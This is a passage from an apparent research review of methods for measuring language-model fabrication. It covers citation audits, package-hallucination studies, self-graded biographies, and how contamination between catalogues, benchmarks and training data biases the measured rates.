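Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, treated a missing record only as a reason to look further. They searched Semantic Scholar for 904 references to computing-education publications and found no match for 239. Two people then searched by hand for these works and for 225 others whose authors seemed wrong. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated only if they found no valid record of it and it contained demonstrably false details. They confirmed three fabricated references at the field's main conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

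### Counting only the excess

Millions of references are too many to check this way, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an overall rate without deciding which individual references were fabricated. The study collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found no match for 4.9% of the references, or more than five million.

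They then reduced false alarms in steps. First, a language model removed entries that did not look like academic works, such as news articles. This lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again more carefully lowered it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted any with a clear match or with citations in several papers.

Some real works still went unmatched, but the unmatched rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and then it rose. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier rate as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. Before language models, f was close to zero, so the unmatched share was about m. Subtracting m from the later share leaves f × (1 − m), which is close to f when m is small.

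By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which mainly holds preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, and 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv. It was 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. The researchers estimated that the four archives would gain 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

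This method requires m to stay the same over time. If databases had become slower to index new works, or authors had begun to cite more obscure ones, m would have risen and the excess would include real references. A rise in m of only 0.2 percentage points would account for half of the arXiv figure. But the excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44), and it was about 2.2% in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Changes in indexing would not easily explain these patterns, so fabrication probably accounts for most of the rise.

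Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a different audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabrications, or about one in 24,000. Badalova and Mayr, who compared the two audits, report that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. If the average number of references per paper and of fabrications per affected paper had stayed the same, about 0.013% of references would have been fabricated in early 2026. That is still only a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive some months earlier.

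The gap probably comes mostly from what each audit could detect. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total, and invented papers are less likely to have an identifier. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, their program first compared each reference with the record for its identifier. If the two differed and filters did not rule out a false alarm, it searched four databases for the cited work. It labelled the reference a fabrication if it could not find the work, and a reference error otherwise.

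A reference was therefore flagged only if it conflicted with one record and was missing everywhere else. This made false alarms rare, and 91% of the flagged references were fabricated. But Practical Neurology notes that the researchers did not estimate how many fabrications they missed, so their figure for fabrication is close to a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues also consider their estimate conservative, but it would be too high if m had risen.

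These figures don't measure how often a language model fabricates references, because most of the references came from people, and authors remove some of the false ones that a model suggests. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced.

### Baselines for tests of models

A tester can get a baseline by grading statements known to be true in the same way as the model's statements and counting how many fail. A test of a model cannot use data from before language models existed as its baseline.

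Giordano and Razniewski did this for BeQu, using the statements in their own reference collection. Their judge accepted only 64.1% of the 45,312 statements, including about nine in ten from Wikipedia but only 56.2% from other web pages. The judge gets only ten short passages for each claim, and these sometimes lack the one that supports it. Some of the web statements were also badly extracted or about something else, so some rejections were correct.

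In a test with false claims, the judge accepted only 2.2% of 3,065 Wikipedia statements in which each value had been replaced with one from another entity, such as somebody else's birthplace. It therefore rarely accepts a false claim, at least when the error is this crude, but it often fails to confirm a true one.

These controls show how much a correction depends on m. Across the 20 models, the judge did not confirm 35.7% of claims. If m is 8.5%, the share of Wikipedia statements that failed, the formula gives a fabrication rate of about 30%. If m is 35.9%, the share of all reference statements that failed, the rate comes out just below zero, which can't be right because the judge found contradictions for 11.5% of the claims.

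Neither value of m is quite suitable. The Wikipedia statements are all in the reference collection, so the 8.5% leaves out true facts that the collection lacks. There could be many of these, because the 20 web documents for an entity contained on average only 41% of the information in 200 documents. The 35.9% includes faulty statements that the judge was right to reject. A better control would use hand-checked true statements from sources outside the collection and would calculate m separately for popular and rare entities. Without separate values, the correction could not remove a false trend like the one in the musicians example.

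### Registries where absence is decisive

Claims about whether a software package exists don't need this correction. PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) list every package they offer, so m is practically zero even for the most obscure packages.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, used this to check 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

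Even here, the tester must check the right name against a current list. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and at first compared their answers with old package lists. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries instead and corrected several other errors. Every model's fabrication rate fell by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned.

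Corrections reduced the number of fabricated mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest correction removed 189 mentions of names that were correct in the code but differed from the package's name. For example, Python code imports the package PyYAML as "yaml". Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model named them but were not on the old lists. Most of the other corrected mentions were strings that no registry would accept as a name.

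Python also comes with a standard library of modules that developers don't need to install. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models had an average fabrication rate of 24.7% for Python packages. Counting standard modules as missing packages would have raised the average to 32.3%.

A model may have invented a package name before the package existed. Spracklen and colleagues warn that an attacker can register a name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code. A simple lookup would then count the model's answer as correct. Churilov therefore compared the date of each package with the time of the model's answer. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) became real packages within about six months, and at least one contained malware. These 25 hardly affect the measured rate, but the number will grow if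 testers wait longer before checking.

These studies are a good model for grading but weak evidence about rare entities, because about half of the prompts came from descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language, and most of the others came from popular questions on a programming forum.

### When the subject does the grading

People can also judge claims about their own lives that no catalogue records. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. He is a software researcher who is not widely known and has no known namesakes.

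Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no errors, while the worst made at least ten. One model gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, which a good catalogue could have contradicted. Another credited him with a research tool that his former students had built without him. Grok 4 wrote that he was interested in photography, which is false. A catalogue would have no record to match that claim or contradict it, because nobody lists the hobbies a researcher does not have.

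Self-grading avoids the coverage problem, but this test used only one person and one prompt. It also counted errors without dividing them by the number of claims. The longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano, one of the models with no errors. A low count may just reflect a short or cautious answer. Nobody else checked his marks, and people can misremember dates or disagree about who deserves credit for a project.

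Monperrus tried to automate the grading by giving language models a list of the errors he had already found and asking them to spot the same ones in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of the known errors with few false alarms, while GPT-4o mini found only 34%. But a model that works from such a list can't detect fabrications that aren't on it, so the subject of the biography would still have to read each new model's answers.

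## How does contamination distort the measured rate?

Comparing a model's answers with a catalogue's records works best when neither comes from the other. Contamination is any path by which the test, the catalogue and the training data influence one another. Models train on the catalogues, published tests end up in training text, and models have written some of the newer records. Some paths make the measured fabrication rate too low and others make it too high, and we have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

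### Models that have read the catalogue

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) built 20,000 questions from Wikidata for *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*. They thought it unfair to ask about facts that the models had never seen, so they used a statement only if its subject had a Wikipedia article that contained the value. They assumed that every model they tested had trained on Wikipedia. This is a sensible way to test recall, but half of the questions are about the least-viewed quarter of subjects, and even those subjects have an article that contains the answer.

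If newspapers and websites mention two villages equally rarely but only one has a Wikipedia article, the test can include only that one, and a model is more likely to know about it. A fabrication rate measured on such villages will therefore be too low for equally obscure places outside Wikipedia. The size of this bias is hard to estimate. WildHallucinations found more errors about entities without a Wikipedia page, but those were probably more obscure in other ways too. A fairer comparison would match entities by how often they appear in text outside Wikipedia.

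The overlap also affects grading. Wikipedia and Wikidata pages make up 21% of the web documents that Giordano and Razniewski collected for BeQu, in addition to each entity's own Wikipedia article. If a model has learned an error from these pages, the judge may well accept it. Likewise, if a model had learned from Wikidata that the foundry Susse Frères created Giacometti's sculpture, it would have passed a test based on that record.

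The problem extends beyond Wikipedia. Li tried to leave out questions about machine-learning researchers because training text covers their work so heavily that including them would inflate accuracy.

The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) describes a project that converted 30 million Wikidata entries into a form that language models can use more easily. This mainly matters for models that search, but developers could also use the data in training.

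### Published questions and answers

Testers usually publish their questions and answers so that others can repeat the test. Giordano and Razniewski warn that developers may then collect them as training data, by accident or on purpose. Later models would fabricate less on those questions without knowing more about rare entities in general, so progress would look faster than it is. Giordano and Razniewski do not measure this effect.

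BeQu argues that it is less exposed to contamination because its open requests have no short answers to memorise. However, its public release includes 1.1 million reference statements and 387,732 graded statements with the judge's verdict and explanation. A model trained on this material would see much of the answer key. The release also contains nearly two million statements that models produced, many of them false. A model that learned these without the verdicts might fabricate more, so it is uncertain whether contamination would raise or lower the measured rate.

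Li's results suggest a way to detect leaked questions. So far, newer open models recall hardly any more facts than older ones of the same size. Li has published all the questions, so if later models suddenly do better on them but not on new questions of the same kind, leakage will be the most likely explanation.

Shared errors are another sign of a common source. Li looked at questions about rare facts that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. The median rate was zero for models from different companies, and the rate was 30–55% for versions built on the same underlying model. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36–50% of such errors with models from four other companies, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it heavily on the output of other models. If so, training on another model's output can transfer its fabrications, and agreement between models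 is weak evidence that an answer is true.

### Invented papers that acquire records

Google Scholar creates records marked "[CITATION]" for some works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists. This helps with old books that exist only in print, but it can also create records for works that don't exist. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original error. But those papers are so poor that their dates may also be wrong. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the nonexistent paper, the response described it as real and pointed to another journal's web page that cited it.

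Such records are becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues looked for references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers indexed by Google Scholar. The share of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives in the study.

Moderators and journals catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation, and that 85% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the published article. Most of the affected articles will probably stay in the literature. Topaz told Retraction Watch, in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that a correction may be more proportionate than a retraction when an article has only one or two incidental fabricated references. Of the articles his team flagged, 91% had one or two fabricated references.

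A test that accepts any title cited by several papers can accept a fabrication. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes such a rule, which Zhao and colleagues used in their audit. If they could find no proper record of a work, they still counted it as real if Google Scholar showed at least three citations to it or its exact title appeared in at least three records. They required three because Google Scholar sometimes indexes an invented title from the paper that introduced it.

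Three citations may not be good evidence that a work exists, because the citing authors may not all have read it. Authors often copy references from one another. Tay cites a 2003 study by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who estimated that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. A language model might also suggest the same invented title to several authors.

Suppose an audit treats a title as real once it has three citations. If one author publishes a reference to an invented paper, the audit counts one fabrication. If a second author copies the reference, it counts two. If a third copies it, the title has three citations and the audit counts none. The rule therefore makes the measured rate too low and misses the fabrications that have spread furthest.

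Zhao and colleagues chose lenient rules, and they found the same upward trend when they required only two citations, so the rise does not depend on the exact threshold. But both versions accept widely copied titles, so comparing them cannot show how many fabrications either one missed. The audit by Topaz and colleagues could have the same problem, since CIDRAP lists Google Scholar among the four databases used in the audit. A tester can exclude citation-only records, but would then reject some real works that Google Scholar lists only as citations.

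Loose title matching can also count fabricated papers as real. Zhao and colleagues treated two titles as the same if the longer one began or ended with the shorter one, and the shorter one had at least ten letters or digits. An invented paper called "Deep Learning for Village Archives" could therefore match the real paper "Deep Learning". *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes a similar mix-up. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

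According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not seem to create records for references they cannot match. But false records can reach OpenAlex in other ways. A contributor to an online discussion, *"Ghost authors" at Stockholm University in OpenAlex*, found three fake articles in OpenAlex, all with identifiers registered at Crossref. One identifier led to an article and the other two led to error pages. A tester who only checked that the identifiers were registered would have accepted all three. The contributor found them by chance, so the case does not show how common such records are.

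Fake articles can distort measures of rarity as well. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes papers on preprint servers that seem designed to inflate someone's citation count. One conference submission from 2025 had more than 100 citations. If a tester sorts papers by citations, an obscure paper with inflated citations will be grouped with better-known ones. Models will probably still fabricate its authors, which raises the measured fabrication rate for that group and makes the effect of rarity look smaller than it is.

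Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn invented references, because developers often train on the same archives. Tay thinks this is unlikely to have much influence, since each false reference is a tiny fraction of the training text, but knows of no study that tests this. The evidence on rare facts supports Tay for most invented titles, because models seldom recall who wrote a paper with few citations, even when the paper is real. A model that searches the web is more vulnerable, because one page containing the false reference may mislead it.

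### Machine-written encyclopedia entries

*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited others in early March 2026. If such an article contains a fabrication, a tester may use the fabrication as the correct answer.

Wikipedia's editors have responded with increasingly strict rules. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete obviously machine-written, unchecked pages without the usual week of discussion (heise online, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*). One sign they look for is "implausible non-existent references" (*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*). On 20 March 2026, editors of the English edition banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content (404 Media, *Wikipedia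 Bans AI-Generated Content*). The exceptions include light editing and translations that the editor checks. If an editor has a history of using AI, others may undo that person's changes without reviewing them, under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. In February 2026, editors of the German edition voted 208 to 108 for a complete ban (Wikimedia Deutschland, *The Challenge of Generative AI*, 2026).

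These rules probably keep some fabrications out, but they don't show how many remain. They also don't cover Wikidata, where false entries may be harder to spot. A false birth year there looks just like a true one, while a machine-written article can contain odd references or a message to the user that someone forgot to delete.

False records can raise or lower the measured rate. Suppose a model supplied 20 false values to a catalogue, and all 20 became recorded answers in a test of 1,000 questions. A second model that gives the true values would have 20 correct answers marked as fabrications, which adds two percentage points to its rate. A model closely related to the first might repeat eight of the false values, and the grader would mark those eight fabrications as correct. The test would then favour models related to the one that produced the false records.

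### Catalogues and models from different dates

Some facts change after a model's training text ends. For KGHaluBench, Robertson and colleagues used Wikidata in about August 2025 to test models with listed training cutoffs from December 2023 to March 2025, so Wikidata was about 5 to 20 months newer than the models' training text. Their example question is about a person's occupation, place of birth and children. A birthplace does not change, but someone may take up a new occupation or have another child during the gap. The grader may then reject an answer that was correct when the training text ended.

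When the database includes changes made after a model's training cutoff, the measured fabrication rate rises, especially for models with early cutoffs. Part of a newer model's apparent advantage may therefore come from more recent training text. An old catalogue may also lack a recent change that is in a newer model's training text, so the grader rejects an answer that is correct today.

Comparing sources from two dates can remove some facts that change over time. Yuan and colleagues took statements from a June 2023 copy of Wikidata and looked for their values in Wikipedia articles from March 2022. They wanted to find facts that models could have seen, but this filter would also usually drop values that were new in 2023, because the older articles would not contain them.

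Catalogues also delete records. In a discussion among OpenAlex users, Schubert and Krug (2026) describe reference lists that point to identifiers no longer in the database. Schubert thinks OpenAlex probably deleted those records because they were duplicates or had other basic errors. A tester who looks up an old identifier in the live database could mistake a deleted record for a fabrication. Keeping a dated copy of the catalogue avoids this and lets others repeat the test with the same records.

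### Models that write, choose or grade the questions

Li asked GPT-5 to write questions at different levels of obscurity. Whatever level the prompt requested, about 82% of the candidate questions fell in the two easiest of the seven tiers. A model can only write a question with a correct answer if it already knows the fact, so Li calls this method "circular by construction". A test written this way would contain too few rare facts, so the measured fabrication rate would be too low. Li therefore drew most of the harder questions from Wikidata and records of researchers. Of the 401 GPT-5 questions in the final set, 318 are in the two easiest tiers.

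It is safer to have a model write only the wording of the questions. Yuan and colleagues had an early version of Claude turn statements from Wikidata into questions, so the model's own knowledge did not limit what the test covered. When the researchers checked 2,000 of these questions by hand, they still had to replace 201 that were ambiguous or that Wikipedia did not support. Such questions tend to raise the measured fabrication rate, because a grader can reject a reasonable answer.

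Choosing questions by what a model knows can cause a larger distortion. Li's sixth tier, for example, contains the questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro alone among the landmark models answered correctly. Gemini 3 models scored up to 94% in this tier, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 72%. Some of the gap may reflect real knowledge, but Li considers the Gemini scores inflated and leaves these models out of the size estimates. The seventh tier has the opposite bias, because it contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong.

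In BeQu, Llama 4 Scout helped select the entities and extracted the reference facts, although it was also one of the models tested. It scored poorly, so its role gave it no obvious advantage. But it removed entities it rated as uninformative, which probably made the test easier for every model.

Models that grade answers make mistakes too. BeQu's judge, Gemma 4, agreed with human ratings on about 80% of 200 statements. In KGHaluBench, the automatic checks agreed with people on 79% of judgments about whether a response described the right entity, and on 88% of judgments about individual facts. A judge may accept a fabrication if it makes the same factual error as the tested model, or reject a true claim if it misses a supporting passage. Li used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and estimated its error rate at 0.1–0.2%, so grading errors probably affect those results much less than the choice of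 questions does.

### What the defences can and cannot fix

A tester can draw a fresh sample from a dated copy of the catalogue. KGHaluBench goes further by generating new questions for every run from Wikidata, which has about 118 million entries, so memorising the questions from one run would help little in the next. But a model trained on Wikidata may have seen the answers to any of these questions, and KGHaluBench still selects only entities with Wikipedia text. Fresh sampling also does not correct false records.

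A copy of the catalogue from before late 2022 would contain very little text written by chatbots, but it would have outdated values, lack newer entities, and still contain human errors.

Private test questions, such as those of *AA-Omniscience*, help keep the answers out of training data. The protection is incomplete because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Secrecy also does not help if the model learned the facts from the same catalogue the tester used, and it makes faulty questions harder for outsiders to find.

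Another defence is to use records created after the model's training cutoff. If the entity itself is also new, such as a festival founded after the cutoff, the model has no facts about it to recall and should abstain, as it should for an invented name. Such questions test abstention with real names, but they don't measure recall of older rare entities.

A record added after a model's training cutoff was not in its training text, but if the record describes an old village, the model may have read about the village elsewhere. Testers can therefore use such records to test the model's memory. But whoever wrote the record may have taken the facts from a web page that the model did read, and newer records are more likely to include machine-written errors. The tester also needs to know the model's cutoff date. Robertson and colleagues took cutoff dates from a public list, and give none for 5 of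 their 25 models.

If a model's training text is published, a tester can search it for the questions, the records and any false values. This can show that the model was exposed to a fact, though searches by name miss some mentions and count others wrongly. It can't show that the exposure changed the answer. Kandpal and colleagues came closer to showing that by deleting relevant documents and training a new model, but each test requires a new training run, which would be very expensive for the largest models.
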